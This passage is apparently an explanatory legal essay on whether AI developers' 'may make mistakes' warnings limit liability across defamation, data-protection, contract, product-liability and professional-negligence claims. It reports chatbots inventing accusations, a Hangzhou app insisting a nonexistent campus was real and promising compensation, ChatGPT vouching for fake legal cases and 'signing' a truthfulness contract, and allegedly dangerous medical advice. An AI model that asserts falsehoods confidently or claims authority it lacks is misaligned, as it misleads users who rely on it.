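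Two other courts rejected claims against Google, but for reasons that limit what the rulings show about defamation. In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons complained about an AI Overview on penis enlargement. The court dismissed their application in September 2025 because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. The court added that a false Overview could break competition law.

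The Berlin ruling, which Grünecker prefers to the Munich one, concerned how Google's AI tools responded to requests for "scent twins", perfumes that smell like better-known ones. The claim was not for defamation, so LG Berlin II (2026) did not have to decide what Google owes a person whom it falsely accuses. The law firm SKW Schwarz sees a common principle in the two rulings, despite their different approaches, namely that a provider is responsible for an output as its author if users understand the output as the provider's own statement. On that view, responsibility depends largely on evidence about how users read these summaries, and neither ruling makes a label decisive.

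LG Berlin II also observed that Google's AI generates each answer anew, so nobody can reliably reproduce one. Pfitzer advises anyone who finds a false statement about themselves to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time, because the next search may produce different words. For the same reason, an order against three particular texts may not stop the model from making a similar accusation in a fourth.

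Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on the view that a company is responsible for its AI's statements. The orders from Hamburg, Munich and Aachen support him, but the first two concern different products, all three are interim, and the Frankfurt claimants lost. In May 2026, a higher regional court in Hamm reached a similar result under competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal may produce the first guidance on the question from Germany's highest civil court, although a ruling on competition law would not necessarily settle claims about reputation.

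### American claims with more at stake

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger case than Walters. PPC Land reports that it sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated statements about a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading the statements. If it can prove this, it will have shown that readers took the statements as fact and that it suffered damages, which Walters lacked.

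Google could still argue that a reasonable customer would have heeded the warning and checked. Courts ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, not simply what the actual customers believed. If experiments show that most people pay no more attention to an answer's reliability after seeing a general warning, it is harder to argue that a reasonable reader treats the answer as unverified. The experiments so far are too small to settle the matter, and none tested how readers react to an accusation against a business they are thinking of hiring.

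The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued two developers. He sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false statements that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement left the legal questions unanswered. In October 2025, he sued Google for $15 million over other false statements. Google responded publicly that hallucination is a well-known problem that it discloses and tries to reduce.

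As a prominent activist, Starbuck would probably have to prove actual malice. A general warning is weak evidence of that, because a developer can know that its model sometimes makes things up without knowing that a particular accusation is false. A complaint that identifies the accusation and explains the mistake is much better evidence, because the developer can no longer say it was unaware of the problem after receiving it. A notice telling readers to double-check does not explain why the developer left the claim in place. Complaints were also important in Munich and Aachen, so American and German law may be closer on this point than the two best-known rulings suggest.

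The developer's terms can also matter when the person suing is a customer. Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had mixed up his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. In 2024, a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms, so the case produced no public ruling on whether Bing's output was defamatory.

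### The duty to keep personal data accurate

People in the European Union may also have a remedy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Individuals can ask for a correction and complain to a regulator if they don't get one. The Munich publishers could not use this law because it protects individuals, not companies.

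A person can make a data-protection complaint about a false statement even if it did not damage their reputation and nobody else read it. If ChatGPT gets a woman's year of birth wrong when answering her, she has no defamation claim, but she can complain that the data about her is inaccurate. The regulator can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

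noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has used this law to challenge the idea that a warning is enough. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date inside the model. It could block answers to certain questions, but that would also suppress accurate information about him.

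noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. It mixed this invention with true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI said the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved accuracy by adding web search. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model even if ChatGPT no longer displayed it.

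noyb argues that the duty of accuracy applies to the data, so a developer cannot satisfy it by telling readers that the data might be wrong. This makes sense if we think of an ordinary database. A credit agency that recorded a bankruptcy against the wrong person could not leave the entry in place and print "our records may contain mistakes" at the bottom of each report.

Developers can reply that a language model does not necessarily store a sentence about Holmen that someone could find and correct. Under the GDPR, accuracy also depends partly on the purpose for which an organisation uses the data, and a warning might help to show that the purpose is to generate plausible text, not to keep records about people. That argument is difficult for a company to make if it also promotes its chatbot as a source of facts. It is stronger against a demand to remove every trace of an error from the model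 than against a demand to stop displaying a known error.

European regulators gave noyb's position some support in May 2024. In a preliminary report, their joint taskforce on ChatGPT concluded that telling users about unreliable output was useful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. It observed that users were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate. The report does not bind courts or specify an acceptable error rate.

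The complaints have moved slowly. The Austrian regulator passed the first one, about the public figure's date of birth, to Ireland because OpenAI provides ChatGPT to Europeans through an Irish company. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025, when noyb filed the complaint about Holmen. By then, the public figure had been waiting almost a year for a decision.

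## Claims by users who relied on a wrong answer

Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer has usually seen the warning and accepted the terms, unlike a person defamed in a chatbot's output, who may never have used it. How much the warning and terms affect the user's claim depends on the kind of harm and on where the user lives.

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. The chatbot gives twice the correct dose, and the user takes it, damages their liver and faces $60,000 in medical bills. Another user, who owes $8,000 in tax, asks when their return is due, and the chatbot gives a date three weeks too late. The IRS generally charges 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month that a return is late, so the mistake costs $400. Both users pay $20 a month for the chatbot and have seen the notice that it can make mistakes.

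### What the terms leave a user to claim

OpenAI's consumer terms for the United States and most other countries outside Europe offer ChatGPT "as is", with no warranty that it is accurate, and users accept that they use its outputs at their "sole risk". OpenAI also excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, and caps its other liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months.

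For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240, which would cover 60% of the tax penalty but only 0.4% of the medical bills. Either user might get nothing, because OpenAI could argue that a penalty or a hospital bill is a consequential loss, one that results from what the customer did with the service. Anthropic's exclusion is broader, because a clause in its consumer terms, quoted in ConductAtlas (2026), rules out direct as well as indirect damages.

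OpenAI's terms also keep most disputes out of court. A user who can't settle informally within 60 days must go to arbitration, where a retired judge or a California lawyer decides the case, usually by video. Users give up the right to have a jury trial or join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and can still take individual claims to small claims court.

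Small claims court is probably the best place to recover a single $400 penalty anyway. The ban on class actions matters more when many people receive the same wrong answer. If ChatGPT gave 100,000 people the wrong deadline and each lost $400, they would lose $40 million in total, but few would file claims on their own. Arbitration also produces no public ruling, as in Jeffery Battle's dispute with Microsoft, so courts have fewer chances to decide what legal effect the warnings have.

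American law limits these clauses, though less than European law does. OpenAI's terms are subject to California law, which does not let a company excuse itself from liability for fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a company can't cap damages for wilful injury either. Courts are more willing to enforce clauses that cover ordinary carelessness, but not for every kind of service. In 1963, the same court refused to let a hospital make patients sign away their right to sue for negligence, because the public needed its services and patients had no power to bargain. A user who took the wrong dose could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that answers medical questions. OpenAI could reply that the user was free to ask a pharmacist instead.

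### The same warning under European law

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same accuracy warning, word for word, but few of the clauses that protect the company. Consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom face no cap on damages and no compulsory arbitration. OpenAI promises them "reasonable skill and care", and they can sue in their local courts under the law of the country where they live. Anthropic also has a separate version of its terms, under which customers contract with its Irish company.

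OpenAI restores the liability cap for anyone in Europe who uses ChatGPT for business. A self-employed plumber in Lyon who is given the wrong deadline for a business tax return could therefore recover no more than an American user. The cap would not apply if the plumber had asked about a personal return.

The difference between consumers and businesses comes from the law on unfair terms. Under an EU directive of 1993, a standard term that a consumer could not negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that exclude or limit a company's liability for killing or injuring a consumer, those that inappropriately limit consumers' rights when the company performs badly, and some that force consumers into arbitration. A court still judges each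 term in context. British law is stricter on some points. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, or contract out of the duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill.

A notice that ChatGPT may be inaccurate is harder to challenge as unfair than a term that takes away a right, because the notice describes the service. However, the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 limits how far a company can lower its customers' expectations. A digital service has to be as good as consumers can reasonably expect, and that depends partly on the company's advertising. A company can supply something worse only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. Clicking to accept a long contract that mentions errors is unlikely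 to be enough.

Not every wrong answer breaks the directive, because consumers can reasonably expect a chatbot to make some mistakes. One wrong tax date might not show that the service was substandard. The directive entitles consumers to a correction, a lower price or a refund, but leaves damages to national law. Under the directive, the taxpayer might recover some of the $20 subscription, but not the $400.

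OpenAI's warning could help a European user who claims damages. The company's European terms exclude its liability for some losses, but not for those that were "reasonably foreseeable" when the user accepted the contract. Because OpenAI tells every user that its answers may be wrong, it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a loss from a wrong answer. The user would still have to show that OpenAI broke a duty, for example by failing to use reasonable skill and care.

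### Warning about a danger and removing it

An injured person can also sue under *product liability* law, which makes manufacturers responsible for defective products even to people who have no contract with them. The person can claim *failure to warn*, meaning that the maker did not adequately warn of a foreseeable danger, or *defective design*, meaning that the maker should have made the product safer. An adequate warning defeats a claim for failure to warn, but not necessarily one for defective design.

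American law once gave warnings more weight. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. In the 1965 version, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. In the 1998 version, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design must do so, and a warning that leaves much of the danger in place is not a substitute. The Institute reasoned that some users never see a warning, and others forget it or briefly lose concentration.

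The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in 1998 to a mechanic who tried to fit a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel. He had seen a prominent label on the tyre warning against this. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design for the tyre's inner edge existed and competitors already used it.

The user who took too much painkiller could make a similar argument. The developer could have made the model check the official drug label before answering, blocked doses above the label's maximum, or had the model refer the user to a pharmacist. Checking the label might add a second or two to the response time, while refusing to discuss doses would deprive many people of correct answers.

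Commentators in the National Law Review point out that it is difficult to prove that a language model could have had a safer design, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. This is a less serious problem if the plaintiff, instead of having to find the faulty part of the model, can propose a safeguard around the model, such as checking doses against drug labels, and test how many wrong doses the safeguard would have stopped.

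California, where many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are pending, has its own two tests for defective design. A plaintiff can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the product's design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A general warning could help a developer under the first test, since people who know that ChatGPT makes mistakes may expect less of it. It is less useful under the second if the developer could have reduced the design's risks at little cost.

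A failure-to-warn claim depends largely on how specific a warning has to be. A leaflet that said only that a medicine "may have side effects" would not adequately warn of internal bleeding, and "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is at least as vague. A developer could argue that it did not need to warn, because manufacturers don't have to warn of dangers that everyone knows about, and Kelley and colleagues' survey suggests that most Americans already know that AI makes mistakes. But someone can know this and still not realise that a chatbot might recommend twice the correct dose of a drug.

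Plaintiffs usually also have to show that a better warning would have changed what they did, although some states presume that people would have followed it. The research on warnings helps the developer here, because if most people act the same way with or without a warning, a user will find it hard to prove that a better one would have prevented the injury. The same research helps users who claim that the product was badly designed, because the developer has more reason to remove a danger that warnings don't reduce.

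### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, and American courts have traditionally distinguished products from information. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It added that the publisher had no duty to check the text, and so did not have to print a warning that it hadn't. However, the court accepted that other courts had treated pilots' charts as products, since a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book.

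A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), American courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unsettled whether strict liability applies to chatbots.

The first major ruling came on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. The company argued that its chatbot was not subject to strict liability because it was software and not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the case. She ruled, among other things, that the app may be a product and that the defendants owed a duty of care (Rinkerman 2026, *Allegedly Injurious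 Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*).

Conway treated the app as a product only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is a defect in the app, while a character's words look more like expression. A wrong painkiller dose is hard to classify because the dose is content, like the text of the mushroom book, but the user can describe the defect as a missing safety check in the software.

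The company had displayed a notice above its chats stating that everything the characters said was made up. Garcia's claims for failure to warn and defective design both went ahead. The ruling was interim, and the judge considered only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support the claims, so it does not establish that the notice was inadequate. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in a commentary on Mondaq, describes the product question as still open and notes that the case settled before the court decided whether Garcia was right.

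### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the later rulings in cases against OpenAI are about procedure. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who killed himself argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI also cited the clause in its terms under which users rely on outputs at their sole risk. Misuse is a weaker defence when the manufacturer could have foreseen it, and the teenager may never have opened the terms.

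In February 2026, a California judge coordinated several similar lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs' theories include strict liability, negligence and failure to warn. One judge can now decide the questions the cases share, including the effect of OpenAI's warnings, but the coordination order did not decide them.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates sued OpenAI. Courthouse News reports that both claim failure to warn and defective design. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case brought for Soelberg's estate while the state courts dealt with the other. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to the Daily Journal, partly because failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and those might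 differ between harm to oneself and harm to others.

Seeborg was deciding only whether to pause the case, but his reasoning weakens the defense of a company that relies on a general warning. If a warning has to cover the specific risk, a notice that the model makes mistakes covers a wrong dose better than it covers delusions.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

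Several newer lawsuits are closer to the painkiller example, because they allege that someone followed wrong advice:

- In May 2026, a Texas couple sued over the fatal overdose of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson. CBS News reports their allegation that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. They say it gave this advice without warning of the risk (ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*).
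- A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).
- In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures. She died earlier that year (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

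These allegations are unproven. Whether the warning was adequate is a more direct issue here than in the suicide cases, because OpenAI can argue that it told users its answers might be wrong. The plaintiffs can reply that a one-line warning about mistakes is inadequate when the chatbot gives a confident answer tailored to one person's medicines. Parents who sue over their own loss may also say that they never accepted OpenAI's terms.

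Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four private lawsuits that a legal advocacy group filed in San Francisco on October 14. The group expects them to join the coordinated cases. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on the same day also complain of poor tax advice. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1, 2026. None of the rulings described here decides whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is an adequate warning of physical injury.

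### The false campus in Hangzhou

A Chinese court considered what a developer had done to warn its users when it ruled on a claim over a wrong answer. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot app about a university and received information about a campus that did not exist. When he challenged the answer, the app kept repeating that the campus was real. After he produced evidence, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports.

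The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to Song and Wang, two lawyers writing on China Law Insight, or in January 2026, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. Neither side appealed the first-instance ruling, so it is final.

The judges treated generative AI as a service, not a product, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to show that the developer was at fault. A wrong answer alone did not prove fault. The promise of compensation did not bind the developer, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the developer's agent.

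Song and Wang report that the developer met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and by reminding users that the content might be inaccurate. The warning counted in the developer's favour as one part of the care it took, so a developer that gave a warning but made no effort to be accurate could not rely on this ruling with much confidence. Liang adds that Chinese developers have successfully defended claims when they could show conspicuous, repeated warnings and reasonable safeguards, such as having the model retrieve documents before it answers. She advises companies to keep a record of each version of their on-screen warnings.

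Users can still sue after this ruling if they show that a developer was careless and that its carelessness harmed them. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026), a commentary in the magazine Beijing Review, therefore overstates the outcome with the phrase "A landmark ruling says no". This user could show little loss, because he discovered the error during the conversation. Someone who took a dangerous dose because of a wrong answer would have a much stronger claim for damages, and a court might expect more than a routine reminder from a developer whose app answers medical questions.

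### The business owner's lawsuit

*Craddock v. OpenAI*, which a California business owner filed in federal court on July 7, 2026, also involves a chatbot that appeared to make its own promises (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). Craddock designs bridal wear and bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 for help with strategy and documents. She alleges that ChatGPT wrote incomplete and inconsistent confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers believing they protected her designs.

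One night in July 2025, she questioned ChatGPT from midnight until 5 a.m. about whether it was telling the truth. She asked it to sign contracts promising to be truthful and to keep her information confidential. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave her what it called a binding electronic signature under a federal law from 2000.

Craddock accuses OpenAI of failing to warn customers that ChatGPT gives unreliable advice, of misrepresenting what it can do, and of breaking consumer protection laws in California and Colorado. She also wants the court to hold OpenAI to the contract that ChatGPT "signed".

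Her claim for failure to warn looks weak, because OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. She also spent a night questioning ChatGPT's honesty, which suggests that she had doubts. But those doubts may also help her claim, because she asked whether she could trust the answers and says that ChatGPT assured her she could. If a model's output denies a risk that its developer warns about, a court might find that the warning was much less effective, at least for that user.

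The claim based on the signature faces other obstacles. OpenAI's current terms state that they are the entire agreement with the user, and warn that output may not represent the company's views. Under American law, an agent's promise can bind a company if the company led the other side to believe that the agent had authority to make it. Craddock's complaint tries to meet this test by alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to speak with human-like authority. OpenAI advertised an assistant, but that falls short of suggesting that the assistant could sign contracts for the company. Air Canada's chatbot, in contrast, was explaining the airline's own fares.

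Another difficulty is that the complaint describes commercial risk, delay and exposed intellectual property, losses that are hard to value unless a manufacturer copied a design. The law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that the basic question in such lawsuits is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to ask whether there was a blanket warning and whether it was sufficient, and to weigh any proposed fix against its effect on the product.

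### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union has largely settled whether software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers AI and other software, and holds manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Member countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date corrected from December 9 in the original text (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

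Under the directive, any individual who suffers a covered loss can claim, even if they never bought or used the product, but companies cannot. If a father gave his daughter a dose that a chatbot had suggested and it injured her, she could claim even though she had accepted no terms. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. According to Inside Privacy, the directive covers property damage of any amount. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a tax penalty.

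A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so an "as is" clause or a $100 cap has no effect on it. A warning can still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, because courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product. But according to the directive's introductory text, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The European position is therefore much the same as the American Law Institute's.

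The directive also poses a problem for users who rely on wrong answers, because its introductory text states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

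A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong painkiller dose to the newspaper's horseradish column. The user could answer that a newspaper only carries advice a person wrote, whereas the software generated the dose itself, and its purpose is to generate answers. The user's argument seems better, because otherwise the directive would cover AI software but exclude much of the harm a chatbot can do. No court has yet had the chance to decide the point under the new rules.

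Users will also have help proving their claims. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording, which might make the presumption easier to obtain.

In many countries, manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Finland does not allow this defence. Even where it is available, a developer would have trouble using it for hallucinations, because its warning shows that it knew about them.

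Most countries were late in preparing the change. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken initial steps but had not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Faegre Drinker had found differences between the national drafts in June.

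If a country misses the deadline, an injured user there would have to rely on existing national law, because an EU directive does not by itself create obligations between a user and a company. Judges must interpret that national law in line with the directive as far as they can. It is also unclear how the start date applies to a chatbot that was already available but keeps changing. A new model released in 2027 might count as a new product, while a minor update to an old one might not. The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, which still uses its 1987 law, and the status of software supplied online is uncertain under that law.

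### What the warning does to each claim

The table compares what the two users could recover in different places, assuming that each could sue there.

| Route | Wrong dose causing a $60,000 injury | Wrong deadline causing a $400 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, OpenAI's terms outside Europe | $240 at most, unless a court refuses to apply the cap | $240 at most, and possibly nothing |
| Contract, consumer in Europe | No cap; the user must show a breach, such as a lack of reasonable care | The same, but the warning and an easy check weaken the claim |
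| American law, failure to warn | Depends on whether a general notice was specific enough | Generally unavailable for purely financial loss |
| American law, defective design | Can survive the warning if a safer design was reasonable and the court treats the chatbot as a product | Generally unavailable for purely financial loss |
| American law, careless false information | Possible, but the user must have been justified in relying on the answer | Possible, but the warning makes reliance harder to justify |
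| EU Product Liability Directive | Can survive both the warning and the terms, if a wrong answer counts as a defect | Not covered |
| Fault-based approach, as in Hangzhou | The warning helps the developer but may not be enough | The warning and ordinary accuracy measures probably defeat the claim |

If the chatbot counts as a product, American courts generally won't let a contract defeat a claim for physical injury. The $240 cap would then limit the user's contract claim but not the claim for defective design. Whether the chatbot is a product therefore matters far more to the injured user than how OpenAI's terms are worded.

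The warning could still reduce the award. In California, a jury can divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the user. If it found the user 30% to blame for not reading the dose on the packet, the $60,000 would fall to $42,000. The EU directive also lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. Much would depend on how easily the user could have caught the mistake. A user with the packet in front of them would look more careless than one who asked whether two medicines were safe together and had no simple way to check.

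The taxpayer has a weaker case almost everywhere, because the official deadline takes about a minute to find and product liability law does not cover the loss. Their best argument is that the developer advertised the chatbot as reliable for tax questions, which could support a claim under a consumer protection law. With $400 at stake, they would probably do better to ask the tax authority to waive the penalty, which it often does for people who have filed and paid on time for the previous three years.

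## Professionals and businesses that pass on a model's error

A developer's warning that its model makes mistakes has most force against professionals and businesses, because they are able to check the model's answers. If an error they pass on harms a client, patient or customer, a court will ask whether they checked. A taxpayer who relied on a chatbot's wrong deadline can say that they asked because they didn't know the answer. An accountant who passes the same deadline on to a client can't say this, because clients pay accountants to know the deadline or look it up.

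### Lawyers and invented cases

In the best-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked a New York federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. The lawyer who did the research told the judge he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make things up. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was.

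In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes him as seeing nothing "inherently improper" in getting help from a reliable AI tool.

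Two years later, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) wrote for the High Court in England that the risks of using AI for legal research "are now well known", which leaves lawyers there little excuse for not knowing them. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, therefore have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. Sharp cited guidance from the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors, which covers the risk described in OpenAI's notice to users in more detail.

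Common knowledge that models hallucinate may help a developer accused of failing to warn users, but it leaves a lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing with no good excuse for not looking it up.

The judgment dealt with two cases. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey cited five nonexistent decisions in a homeless man's claim against a London council. When the council's solicitor couldn't find them, her side replied that the errors were "cosmetic" and that it owed him no further explanation. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI for her research but later said she might have unknowingly drawn on AI-generated summaries in search results. In the other case, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

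New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, and negligence is not enough. A general warning that a model makes mistakes is weak evidence of such knowledge, as it is of actual malice in defamation. The council's letter about the five cases damaged Forey's position much more.

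### How much a lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (GAI) in July 2024, as guidance that courts and state regulators can follow or ignore. As quoted by Vaquill, the opinion lets the amount of checking "depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", but it leaves lawyers fully responsible for their work however much they check. This resembles Hirschoff and Calabresi's proposal for strict liability, because whoever decides how much to check also bears the consequences of checking too little.

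Paying for a specialist product does not remove the duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research showing that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, from the company behind the legal database Westlaw. The court observed that the risk remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool.

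Judges have also been harsher on lawyers who weren't open about their mistakes. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been "more forthcoming". In June, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That court also suggested that an early admission might have reduced the penalty.

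Charlotin's database contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It listed 1,455 by the middle of May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, 1,492 of them American. Charlotin added about five decisions a day in both periods, although some were older ones he had only just found. The database does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers and litigants used AI without error or submitted a fake without being caught.

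Many of the 2,184 decisions did not punish a lawyer. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, only 116 of those 587 entries record a professional sanction, and many of the others record a warning. But the number of entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers have had the developers' notices and the publicity about Mata throughout that period. The warnings clearly haven't stopped these errors, but far more lawyers now use AI, so the error rate could have fallen.

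An invented case is one of the easiest hallucinations to catch, because anyone who searches a legal database for it will find it missing. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and each search takes five minutes, checking ten citations costs $250. When courts ordered American lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000. Based on that amount alone, checking is worthwhile if there is more than about an 8% chance that the brief contains a fake and the court notices. Lawyers also risk suspension, angry clients and occasionally a very large award, such as $110,204 in an Oregon case, so checking is worthwhile even when that chance is much lower.

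Mistakes about what the law says are harder to catch. Forey's document also stated that a statute required the council to house her client while it reviewed his case, when the statute said only that the council "may" do so. A lawyer who checked only that the statute existed would have missed the error. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 state court rule that partly addresses this problem by requiring verification that the authorities in a filing exist and that the citations are accurate.

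### Physicians who had taken the course

Doctors often can't look up the answer in the same way, because no database lists the correct diagnosis for their patient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training helps them resist a model's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o and access to conventional resources. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

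| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician reports, although nobody made them.

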